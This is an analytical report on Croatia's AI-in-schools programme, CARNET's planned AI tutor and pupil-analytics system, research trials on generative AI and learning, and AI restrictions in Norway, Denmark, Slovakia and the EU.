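On 1 September 2026 CARNET published the version of the course for the last two grades of secondary school, so the course is now available for every grade from the fifth year of primary school onwards. Bug.hr's *Kurikuli o umjetnoj inteligenciji dostupni od 5. razreda* describes how the content changes with age. Fifth-graders start with things they know, such as the way YouTube and TikTok recommend videos. Pupils in the last grades learn to check whether an AI tool is secure, what its age limit is and whether they can stop its maker from training on their data. The guidelines leave largely the same checks to schools.

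At 35 hours a year, a pupil who took the course in all eight grades would receive 280 hours of teaching. The grade 5 version started in September 2025, so the first pupils could complete the full course in the summer of 2033, almost four years after the BrAIn project ends. CARNET has promised that the curriculum will remain available, but it is less clear who will train teachers by then. Pupils in three-year vocational programmes will normally leave school halfway through the new version.

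Juraj Bilić, who heads BrAIn and is CARNET's assistant director for AI, argued that children already use AI, so their education about it cannot be left to chance. He also wanted as many schools and teachers as possible to take up the course, but so far most have not.

### How many schools teach the course

The published figures look contradictory, mainly because they mix two school years. CARNET (2026), in its annual report for 2025, keeps the years apart: 243 teachers taught the course in the trial year, and 372 have taught it since September 2025, according to data from the online gradebook. The 240 schools and nearly 5,200 pupils in Croatia's May note belong to the trial year. Poslovni dnevnik's *Više umjetne inteligencije u školama* reports 121 primary and 84 secondary schools for 2025/2026, or 205 together. The most likely reading is therefore:

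| School year | Schools | Teachers | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 (trial) | About 240 | 243 | Nearly 5,200 |
| 2025/2026 | 205 | About 370 | Unknown |

On an EU web page about digital skills, CARNET gives figures of 240 schools and 370 educators. The educator figure must be from the second year, because the page includes the version of the course for grades 5 and 6, which schools did not have during the trial. The school figure seems to be from the first year. Bug.hr gives 121 and 84 as the totals "so far", which cannot be right if 240 schools taught the course in 2024/2025.

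Croatia's figure of more than 400 teachers does not match the figure for either year. It may come from CARNET's count of 427 education professionals who took part in "development activities", probably a wider group than the people who taught the course.

If the table is right, the number of schools fell by about 15 per cent while the number of teachers grew by half. Both could be true, because a school that added the version for younger pupils may have brought in a second teacher, and a school that had finished the first year could postpone the second until as late as 2029. But the 240 may also include schools that signed up and never started, in which case the number of schools may not have fallen.

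Croatia has 1,326 main schools, by CARNET's count, plus 1,044 branch schools that belong to them. About 18 per cent of the main schools took part in the trial, and about 15 per cent taught the course the following year. The 5,200 pupils in the trial were only 1.2 per cent of the country's 446,719 pupils, and probably under 2 per cent of those in grade 5 and above. Participating schools had an average of about 22 pupils in the trial, or roughly one class each.

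Interest extends well beyond the teachers who teach the course. CARNET reported 2,028 participants in the "Teachers for Teachers" webinars, though it may have counted people once for each webinar they attended. By then, CARNET had held 27 of its 70 planned training activities on AI.

None of these numbers measures how many teachers have read the guidelines or follow them. They also cover only the period before the 2026/2027 school year, the first to begin with the guidelines and the complete set of curricula in place.

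### A post at the Council of Europe

In November the Council of Europe's committee on AI and education unanimously elected Bilić vice-chair at its second plenary meeting, according to Bug.hr's *Hrvatska dobila potpredsjednika Odbora za umjetnu inteligenciju i obrazovanje Vijeća Europe*. The position gave Bilić a role in writing international rules on AI in education. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU.

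At the same meeting, the committee backed further work on a legal instrument for the use of AI systems in education. This could matter more to Croatian schools than the post. The instrument could be a non-binding recommendation to governments or a treaty, which would bind Croatia if the country ratified it and could make compulsory some of what CARNET now only recommends. It is too early to tell which the committee will choose.

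The members also discussed how to protect educational data and evaluate educational technology. Bilić knows both problems from practice, but he also runs the project that is building an AI tutor and a system for analysing pupils' data. Strict rules on data protection or evaluation would make that project harder. CARNET already has the same conflict of interest in Croatia. As vice-chair, though, Bilić does not decide alone, and the other members can correct for his conflict of interest if they know about it.

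### The CroAI guide

The guidelines set conditions for using AI but leave a teacher with a lot of work to do before Monday's lesson. In November CroAI, one of BrAIn's partners, published a free digital handbook that does much of this work. Karlo Knežević wrote it, and it has more than 900 pages and 28 chapters. Bug.hr's *Praktični vodič za nastavnike* lists what it contains, including:

- 88 prompts ready to copy, and step-by-step recipes for tasks such as a worksheet at three levels of difficulty, a quiz or feedback on essays
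- instructions on which data teachers must never enter into an AI tool, and how to check a tool's settings
- a template for a school's own rules on AI and a notice for parents
- 14 printable checklists and seven workshops of 90 minutes each

The template may be the most useful item, because a small school without a lawyer can now start its rules from a draft. Some schools might adopt the draft without discussing it, but that is probably still better than having no rules.

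Knežević also deals with the homework problem by showing teachers how to set up a tutor that asks pupils questions, design tasks that pupils can't simply copy from a chatbot, and have pupils declare their use of AI. Another chapter explains how teachers can run a language model on their own computer. Teachers who can do this don't have to send pupils' work to an outside company, although data protection law still applies to how they handle it.

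The handbook is nine hundred pages long, and Knežević doesn't expect most teachers to read all of it. It has four levels, from a first conversation with a chatbot to building and connecting small tools, and readers can stop wherever they like. It also states what kind of evidence is behind each claim from research.

The prompts, templates and some invented practice data are also on GitHub, a website where programmers share files, along with an overview of AI tools that Knežević updates regularly. GitHub keeps a dated record of every change, and a school would need such a record to keep up with CARNET's "living document".

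Bug.hr reports that the handbook covers what data protection law, the AI Act and CARNET's guidelines require. A teacher who finds all three together may well treat CARNET's voluntary guidelines as law.

The handbook shows that people close to the project take the guidelines seriously, but it is not an independent assessment. CroAI exists to promote AI and works with CARNET. In 2025, for example, it arranged for pupils from eight schools that teach the course to visit companies such as the car maker Rimac. Feedback from classrooms also reaches CARNET through the project. According to CARNET, 20 teachers kept research diaries in 2025/2026, but these were about the course. The guidelines came out in April, so the diaries could cover only about the last two months of lessons under them. A teachers' union, or researchers with no part in BrAIn, could better judge whether the guidelines save teachers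 work or add to it.

### The Virtual Learning Assistant

CARNET's most ambitious product for pupils is the Virtual Learning Assistant, an AI tutor. Pupils will be able to ask it questions in Croatian at any hour, by typing or speaking. According to Croatia's note to the Council of the European Union, the assistant supports a wide range of subjects, adapts to each pupil's needs and pace, and should eventually cover the whole curriculum. Teachers set the learning goals.

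Like ChatGPT, the assistant is based on large language models. Under CARNET's project plan, teachers comment on how the model performs, and the developers adjust it and evaluate it again, in repeated rounds. Teachers also help to set the criteria for the assistant's teaching materials, and to select and adapt those materials. If a pupil asks why Ban Jelačić abolished serfdom in 1848, a general chatbot answers from its training data, while the assistant could rely on a text that a history teacher has checked. This should reduce mistakes, especially on Croatian subjects, but it cannot eliminate them, because the model still generates each answer.

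The plan doesn't specify how the model will use the materials. The software could look up a suitable passage for each question a pupil asks and show the source. Alternatively, the developers could train the model on the materials in advance, which would make a wrong answer harder to trace. Looking passages up would suit the guidelines better, since pupils are supposed to check what AI tells them.

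According to CARNET, a test version of the assistant was almost complete at the end of 2025. In May 2026 Croatia said the assistant was in its final testing phase and that the rollout was BrAIn's next key step. It is unclear whether the assistant has since left testing.

Croatia is also developing a small national computing centre for AI in education. It wants to use the centre to store and process pupils' data within the country and to run models adapted to the Croatian language. Pupils would then not have to send their questions to a foreign chatbot company.

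Running the assistant on local computers does not make its answers more accurate, and a small centre can serve only a limited number of people at once. If one Croatian pupil in twenty opened the assistant on the same evening, more than 22,000 would be waiting for a reply. Croatia did not include the centre's capacity or opening date in its note. If the assistant is ready before the centre, it will have to run elsewhere at first, and parents should know where before they agree to it.

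### The recommendation system

The assistant responds to pupils' questions, while CARNET's planned recommendation system would look for patterns in data about pupils and report them. CARNET describes the method as data mining and predictive analytics. In practice, analysts would search records from earlier years for signs that tended to come before a certain result. They might find, for instance, that pupils who missed many lessons in October and whose maths grades fell before Christmas often failed the year. They would build a model from such signs, test it on pupils whose results they already know, and then apply it to current pupils.

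Pupils would see the resulting recommendations and the comparison with their peers, while parents and school staff would receive the early warnings.

Much of the data already exists. CARNET reports that more than 150,000 people, including over 65,000 pupils, use its current learning analytics system, and 1,381 schools use its online gradebook. It also plans to draw on Informativka, the messaging platform it recommends to teachers for contacting parents. By the time of the annual report, users in 1,190 schools had exchanged more than 108,000 messages on it. CARNET expects the platform's data to show users' needs and habits. If that involves reading messages and not just counting them, CARNET could learn that a mother has not replied since March and also that she is in hospital.

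On the EU page, CARNET writes as if the system already analyses pupils' achievements and learning patterns, but its own English project page still describes the system as a plan. The annual report suggests that progress is somewhere in between, since CARNET developed new functions in the system in 2025 that collect data for the Virtual Learning Assistant. Parts of the system therefore exist, but this does not establish that any parent has received a warning.

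### Testing both systems against the guidelines

In its announcement of the guidelines, CARNET called for "continuous human oversight" of AI tools, and the guidelines list large-scale data collection as a risk to privacy. Its own two systems should meet at least the same standard:

| Question | Virtual Learning Assistant | Recommendation system |
|---|---|---|
| Can a family refuse? | Yes, a parent has to opt in | Unclear |
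| Does it use grades? | No, according to Croatia | Probably, since it analyses achievement |
| Who sees the result first? | The pupil | Unclear |
| Main safeguards | Parental consent, limits on data, storage in Croatia | Privacy protection from the start, training for users |

Parental consent is a safeguard if refusing doesn't disadvantage the child. If a teacher sets homework in the assistant, pupils whose parents said no need an equivalent task without it. Parents will also want to know whether they can read the conversations, since most parents in the well-being study wanted insight into their children's use of AI. But if parents can read everything, a fourteen-year-old may not ask the assistant questions they would never ask in front of a parent. CARNET has to decide how much parents can read before it asks for consent, or they won't know what they are agreeing to.

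Withholding grades is sensible but protects pupils less than it seems to, because a pupil who needs six explanations of fractions reveals a lot about their maths grade to the assistant. Croatia mentioned grades only as an example of sensitive data that it does not share, and CARNET has not specified which data the recommendation system collects for the assistant. A public list of those data, and how long CARNET keeps each kind, would settle most of these doubts.

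Human oversight is harder to arrange for an AI tutor that pupils use at ten in the evening. A teacher whose 25 pupils each have four conversations a week would have 100 to read. Nobody will read them all, so oversight would have to mean reading a sample, giving pupils an easy way to report wrong answers, and alerting an adult quickly if a child seems to be in danger. Having teachers define the learning goals is useful, but they do this before the conversation starts, so it doesn't catch mistakes made during it.

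It matters a lot who receives the recommendation system's warnings first. A form teacher who sees a warning before anyone else can recognise when the "deviation" comes from a broken leg or a shared family laptop. If the parents receive it at the same time, they see it before anyone has checked it. CARNET plans to train users, online and in person, so that they do not misread the system. Such training is realistic for school staff, but much harder for the parents of more than 400,000 pupils.

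The comparison with peers also creates a privacy risk, especially in branch schools, which are often very small. If a grade has only two pupils, each can work out the other's result from the average. CARNET can prevent this by hiding the comparison for groups below a certain size.

The lack of a promised opt-out matters more for this system than for the assistant, because pupils can stop using a tutor but schools will still record their grades and absences. CARNET may have good legal grounds for analysing this data without consent, as part of a public task, but if it does so, it should publish its data protection impact assessment and let families see and correct the data behind a warning. The ethics commission that worked on the guidelines could review both systems before their release, if it is independent enough to reject them.

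### An essay-scoring project outside BrAIn

CARNET is also a partner in AISE, an EU Erasmus+ project that relates to the guidelines' clearest rule. The partners are developing a platform to assess secondary pupils automatically from their written work, using texts from the start of the school year that education experts have graded. In its annual report, CARNET describes the platform as support for teachers and principals, but also says that automated AI tools replace traditional methods of evaluation.

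These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and only the first is compatible with the guidelines' rule that teachers keep control of the final evaluation. The platform would probably also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties once they apply.

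## Supervised use or prohibition: the evidence and other governments' choices in 2026

CARNET's guidelines assume that AI helps pupils when a teacher directs its use and harms them when they rely on it alone. The Croatian well-being study could not test this assumption because it recorded habits and opinions, but experiments in other countries can at least partly test it. In 2026, several governments decided to keep generative AI out of younger pupils' schoolwork.

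### The experiment in Turkish maths classes

The best-known experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large secondary school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils different kinds of help with maths. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), and PNAS published the study in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils came from about fifty ordinary classes in grades 9 to 11, and the experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions.

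The researchers randomly assigned pupils to three groups for the practice problems. One group worked without AI. Another used a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints but not the solution. All pupils then took an exam without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
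|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127 per cent higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI had averaged 60 points out of 100 in the exam, the plain-chatbot group, scoring 17 per cent lower, would have averaged about 50.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, pupils with AI also overestimated how much they had learned. This overconfidence makes the problem harder to correct, because a pupil who feels ready for the exam has little reason to revise.

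The harm arose in ordinary school lessons, so having pupils use a chatbot in class does not by itself protect them. The harm depended on whether the chatbot gave away the answer. A version that gave hints instead prevented the harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that its users only matched the exam scores of pupils who had done the problems on their own. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were very successful.

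The experiment therefore supports the guidelines' warning about dependence better than their suggestion that guided AI improves learning. It also covered only one school, one subject and a few topics.

### What 52 papers out of 1,686 can show

Reliable evidence beyond Turkey is still scarce. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues published a review for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education. The hub's collection held 1,686 papers by the end of June, but only 52 met the review's standard for showing cause and effect. Many of the others review earlier work or describe how people use AI, but some are experiments that did not meet the standard. Of the 868 papers new to the collection, 201 were randomised trials or compared similar groups, and only 32 met the standard. An AI model did much of the first screening, so it may have rejected some good studies before a researcher saw them.

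Walker and colleagues found that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce their work, though neither use improves learning consistently. This is close to CARNET's assumption, but the distinction is between ways of using AI rather than between supervised and unsupervised use. Pupils can ask for an explanation alone at home or copy an answer in a supervised lesson.

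An experiment with 211 American undergraduates shows that unguided use can help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave them up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students in half the rooms could use AI, with no instructions on how to use it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most had asked the chatbot to explain things.

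The 9 per cent of AI users who mainly had AI write for them handed in better essays, but their advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. The students chose how to use AI, so those who delegated the writing may have differed in other ways. They were also undergraduates, who are better at managing their own studying than most twelve-year-olds, so the findings may not apply to younger pupils.

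*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) provides better support for teacher direction. Before the trial, each instructor wrote a plan for using AI in a particular course, including how it might affect learning. The analysis of learning covered 4,768 students and left out courses where no one could verify that students took their assessments without AI. Croatian teachers could write similar plans to help them check whether a use of AI meets the guidelines' requirement of "clear educational value".

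### Trials with school pupils

Results from schools are less consistent. These are some of the larger or more relevant trials in the review by Walker and colleagues:

| Country | Pupils | What the trial compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,423 in grades 7–8 | Maths with Google's Guided Learning in half the lessons, against standard lessons | Higher maths scores with AI after eight weeks |
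| United States | 6,997 in grades 6–8 | A maths practice platform with and without an AI tutor | Slower practice and no overall gain on a later test |
| England | 344 aged 14–15 | Studying a text with a chatbot, by taking notes, or both | Notes, with or without the chatbot, beat the chatbot alone |
| Germany | 391 in grades 10–11 | Comments on English essays from GPT-4 or a teacher | No significant difference in revisions or later writing |
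| Germany | 241 in grades 7–9 | Ordinary ChatGPT, against a chatbot with added prompts on motivation or study strategies | No significant difference in knowledge |

The trial in Sierra Leone comes closest to what CARNET recommends. Teachers set the goals, pupils worked in pairs with prepared prompts, and the class discussed the results. The gain was 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 60 per cent of those taught in the standard way. But pair work and discussion can help without AI, and the trial did not test the AI separately from them. Google, which makes the software, also helped run the trial. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more, so a school that copied the method might help its stronger pupils most.

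In the American study, the AI tutor improved pupils' answers on one practised item, and only when the platform made them get three questions right in a row before moving on. This suggests that simply adding a tutor to exercises is likely to achieve little. In England, pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but they learned least when they used it alone, so their opinion is a poor guide to whether a tool is working.

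*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with much closer supervision, involving 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Human tutors reviewed every message from Google's LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching, before the pupil saw it. These pupils did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone, and better on new topics. An ordinary classroom chatbot will have far less oversight.

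Teachers' use of AI can affect pupils too. Sungu and colleagues gave teachers in Turkey a chatbot for one semester, in a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in grades 5 to 12. Walker and colleagues report that the teachers mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they revised little. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

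An English trial with 259 science teachers was more encouraging. Those who used ChatGPT, with a guide to using it, saved 25 minutes a week on lesson preparation, and the researchers found no loss of quality. Lesson planning is one of the uses the Croatian guidelines approve. The Turkish trial suggests that it is safe only if teachers rework the AI's output, even though pupils never use the software themselves.

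### What carries over to Croatia and to newer models

None of these trials took place in Croatia, and many concern maths or science. They provide little evidence about an essay on a Croatian novel, which has no single right answer to copy.

There is a bigger gap in the evidence on younger pupils. Among the review's studies of pupils' own use of generative AI, the lowest grade listed is the fifth. Outside the review, *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a study in which a chatbot with graduated help improved primary pupils' work on word problems, but presents the result as promising and not yet generalisable. For six- to ten-year-olds, CARNET's approval of supervised use and other governments' restrictions are both based mostly on judgement.

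The models have also changed since these trials. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, and the English text-studying trial used the older GPT-3.5. Models in late 2026 make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which removes one source of harm. Pupils can still copy answers, though, and better models may make this worse, because a pupil who copies from one gets full marks for practice and sees no reason to stop. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini now have study modes that guide pupils with questions, but a pupil at home can switch back to ordinary chat, which the Turkish pupils with the hint-giving version could not do.

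Newer AI tutors can teach. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains among people preparing for the GRE, an American exam for entry to postgraduate study. However, the study counted gains as equivalent if they differed by up to 0.25 standard deviations, which is nearly the whole gain in Sierra Leone. People studying for such an exam also want to learn the material, while a fourteen-year-old doing homework may not.

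CARNET has a good opportunity to gather Croatian evidence if limited computing capacity means it has to introduce its Virtual Learning Assistant in stages. It could draw lots to decide which schools go first, then test pupils in both groups without letting them use AI. The schools that waited would lose little. In the 19-university trial, every instructor in the comparison group chose to introduce the planned use of AI the following term.

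### Norway's line at grade 7

On 19 June 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that pupils in grades 1 to 7 should generally not use generative AI in school. According to *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* (Stan, 2026), pupils aged 6 to 13 may not use AI, those aged 14 to 16 may use it under a teacher's direct supervision, and those aged 17 and over are encouraged to use it appropriately. The policy took effect when the school year began in late August.

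Norway's government asked its education directorate to issue national recommendations, as Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* explains. Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) and other foreign reports called this a ban or near ban. Formally, Norway chose the same kind of instrument as Croatia, but with stricter advice. Pupils who need AI-based tools may keep them, and the directorate is to examine uses of AI in language teaching and in teaching adapted to individual pupils.

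The government's case is about the order in which children learn things. Støre argued that uncritical use of AI makes it easier to skip important steps in learning. The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, added that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-control to use AI well (Elster, 2026, *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*). This is a serious objection to the Croatian approach. CARNET wants pupils to check a chatbot's answers, but a child who is still learning to read cannot compare an answer with a textbook. Pupils also lose little by waiting, since a ten-year-old who starts at fourteen will use quite different tools.

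Norway also pointed to falling results in the international tests PISA and PIRLS. One in four Norwegian pupils reads below the OECD's minimum level for further education and work. The latest rounds available in June 2026 had tested pupils before ChatGPT came out, so AI did not cause the decline. The figures better support the argument that a country with many weak readers should protect the time they spend reading. The government also proposed a legal right to printed learning materials in schools.

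The research fits Norway's age limit less well. The harm in the Turkish experiment occurred in grades 9 to 11, mostly at ages when Norway allows some use, while some of the more favourable results come from children below the limit. Walker and colleagues include two American studies of 4,816 pupils in grade 6, usually aged 11 or 12, whose reading and writing lessons included AI questions and feedback. These pupils scored higher on state tests than pupils in comparison groups. The researchers did not assign pupils at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap, but the studies are still evidence that some guided use can work before the age of 14.

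Nordtun went further in August and asked municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in their rules of conduct, according to Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026). The aim was to protect pupils' privacy, so that they would not have to wonder whether a classmate was filming them.

### Denmark and two American cities

Denmark has moved from permissive advice to an age limit. The Danish Ministry of Education's *Anbefalinger om brug af generativ AI i undervisningen i folkeskolen*, from June 2025, told teachers to use generative AI only where it made sense for the subject and the teaching, much as CARNET does now. Under new national guidelines issued on 25 November 2026, teaching up to grade 9 should normally not use generative AI, and pupils should not use it before grade 7, when they are about 13. From grade 7, they should use it only where it promotes learning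 in the subject.

The Danish guidelines are not a ban either, as Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026) notes, and pupils are to learn about AI from grade 4. Separating lessons about AI from pupils' own use of it would suit Croatia. CARNET could recommend an age limit for use and still offer its AI course in grade 5, with the teacher demonstrating the tools.

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported that New York City had banned it in elementary and middle schools, which children leave at about 14. Los Angeles announced a temporary halt for all students. The argument that pupils should learn basic skills first applies to most of those covered by New York's ban. It is much weaker for a seventeen-year-old in Los Angeles, who may soon need AI at university or work and whom Norway would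 encourage to practise using it. The Los Angeles halt is at least temporary, so the district can reconsider it.

### Whether home use makes a school ban pointless

Supporters of supervised use reply that pupils use AI anyway. In Croatia, about a quarter of primary pupils in the well-being study used it almost daily for learning. In Denmark, 44 per cent of the pupils surveyed in grades 6 and 8 used it for schoolwork, in class or at home. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54 per cent of American middle and high school students used it for schoolwork. Supporters argue that if schools don't teach these pupils to use AI, they will learn from each other and from whatever the chatbot encourages, and children whose parents can help them use it well will have an advantage.

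There is evidence that unsupervised use harms learning. Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million interactions with a maths platform used in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT's release, older students working without supervision spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, but did not cut their time in the same way on problems with graphs. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to the text problems fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. A fall of that size would, for example, reduce the share of correct answers from 80 to 75 per cent. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

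A classroom ban would not have prevented this, nor would a good lesson on checking sources if pupils just wanted to finish their homework. Defenders of restrictions can also argue that the more children use AI at home, the more they need some hours a day without it, and that school is the easiest place to provide them.

Supervised use and prohibition both have merit, and a school can combine them. It can keep AI out of reading, writing and arithmetic practice, have pupils do graded work in class, and let older pupils use a tool that gives hints when the teacher has a reason for it. In the Danish survey, 23 per cent of the pupils who used AI for schoolwork said they got answers without solving the task themselves. That is about one in ten of all those surveyed, so most pupils are not yet handing over their work completely, and their habits are worth protecting.

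### Latvia and Slovakia: guidance, with or without a training system

Latvia made much the same choice as Croatia. Its guidelines for primary and secondary education are recommendations for schools, teachers, pupils and parents. Better Internet for Kids describes them as a possible basis for schools' own rules, so Latvian schools also have to decide many details themselves.

Slovakia has gone much further in preparing teachers. The Slovak Ministry of Education's *Plán zodpovedného využívania AI vo vzdelávaní na Slovensku 2025* sets out a programme for 2025 to 2027 that adds AI to the state curriculum, with teaching due to start in 2026/2027. Children are to have age-appropriate lessons about AI from the lowest grades. In Croatia, only pupils who sign up for the AI course have such lessons.

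According to the plan, qualified teachers taught only 68.7 per cent of informatics lessons in the upper grades of Slovak primary schools in 2022/2023, compared with 92.1 per cent in maths. The ministry therefore planned a common course on AI and digital skills for school staff, under a law that lets it make such training compulsory. It also wants every school to have a digital coordinator, whose job is to help colleagues change how they teach, not to repair computers. When the ministry wrote the plan, about 900 schools shared the equivalent of 590 full-time coordinator posts.

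Slovakia's plan to give 1,000 schools a coordinator whom teachers can ask for help would cost an estimated 21 million euros in 2026/2027 alone. By comparison, CARNET's whole BrAIn project has about 16 million euros for six years. The Slovak plan is also risky because the project that paid for the existing posts was due to end in 2026 and the ministry still had to find lasting funding.

In March 2026, three months later than planned, the Slovak Ministry of Education published *Rámec AI kompetencií pedagogických a odborných zamestnancov*, which describes what school staff should know about AI. It covers five areas: human-centred thinking and well-being, ethics and law, how AI works, its use in teaching, and its use for professional development and administration. Each area has three levels. At the first level of the first area, a teacher recognises situations in which AI could weaken active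 learning. At the second, the teacher designs tasks in which AI supports pupils without replacing their effort, and at the third, the teacher helps to write the school's rules.

New teachers should reach the first two levels by the time they graduate. The document is not yet binding, but the ministry intends to work it into the professional standards for school staff, which are. Croatia's guidelines also call for competent teachers, and a scale like this would help CARNET define competence.

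| Country | Pupils' use of generative AI | Legal force | Teacher training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | No common age limit | Voluntary guidelines | CARNET courses, with no stated minimum |
| Norway | Generally none in grades 1–7 | National recommendations | Expected before older pupils use AI |
| Denmark | None before grade 7 | National guidelines | A priority in the 2025 recommendations |
| Slovakia | Lessons about AI from the lowest grades | State curriculum, plus guidance | Common course planned, which can be compulsory |

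The Norwegian entry on training comes from Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils' use of AI*.

### What the EU agreed in May and proposed in November

The EU leaves the choice between these policies to its members. At their meeting on 11 May 2026, education ministers received Croatia's note on BrAIn and approved joint conclusions on teachers and AI, the Council of the EU's *Zaključci Vijeća o učiteljima i nastavnicima u doba umjetne inteligencije (UI)* (2026). Such conclusions are political commitments and do not bind schools.

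The ministers favoured guided use. They invited governments to support AI tools that add pedagogical value and do not replace the teacher's role or relationship with pupils. In their view, teachers should learn about AI during their initial training, when they start work and throughout their careers, and should help to choose and evaluate the tools. The ministers also asked governments to consider the effect on teachers' workload.

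The conclusions also reflected some of Norway's concerns. They warned that reliance on generative AI could gradually weaken critical thinking, and that too much screen and AI use could make it harder for younger pupils to concentrate and acquire skills. They called for guidance and supervision suited to pupils' age but set no age limit, so both Croatia's and Denmark's approaches are consistent with them.

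The ministers also distinguished general-purpose AI from tools designed for education. The Turkish experiment supports that distinction, but the German trial with added prompts found no advantage over ordinary ChatGPT. Schools should check what a tool does when a pupil demands the answer, rather than rely on the label "educational". The preference for tools developed in the EU helps CARNET's case for its own assistant, though a tutor that gives away answers could do as much harm if it were made in Croatia as if it were made in the United States.

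On 5 November 2026 the European Commission followed with a package of measures to help schools prepare pupils and teachers for AI. It includes a pilot certificate for 15-year-olds and plans to modernise vocational education, according to Novinky.cz's *Umělá inteligence mění školy. Brusel chce připravit žáky i učitele*. If Croatia joins the pilot, most of its 15-year-olds will enter it without having taken the AI course. Vocational pupils could benefit from the modernisation plans, since some of those in BrAIn's trial could not see what AI had to do with their trade.
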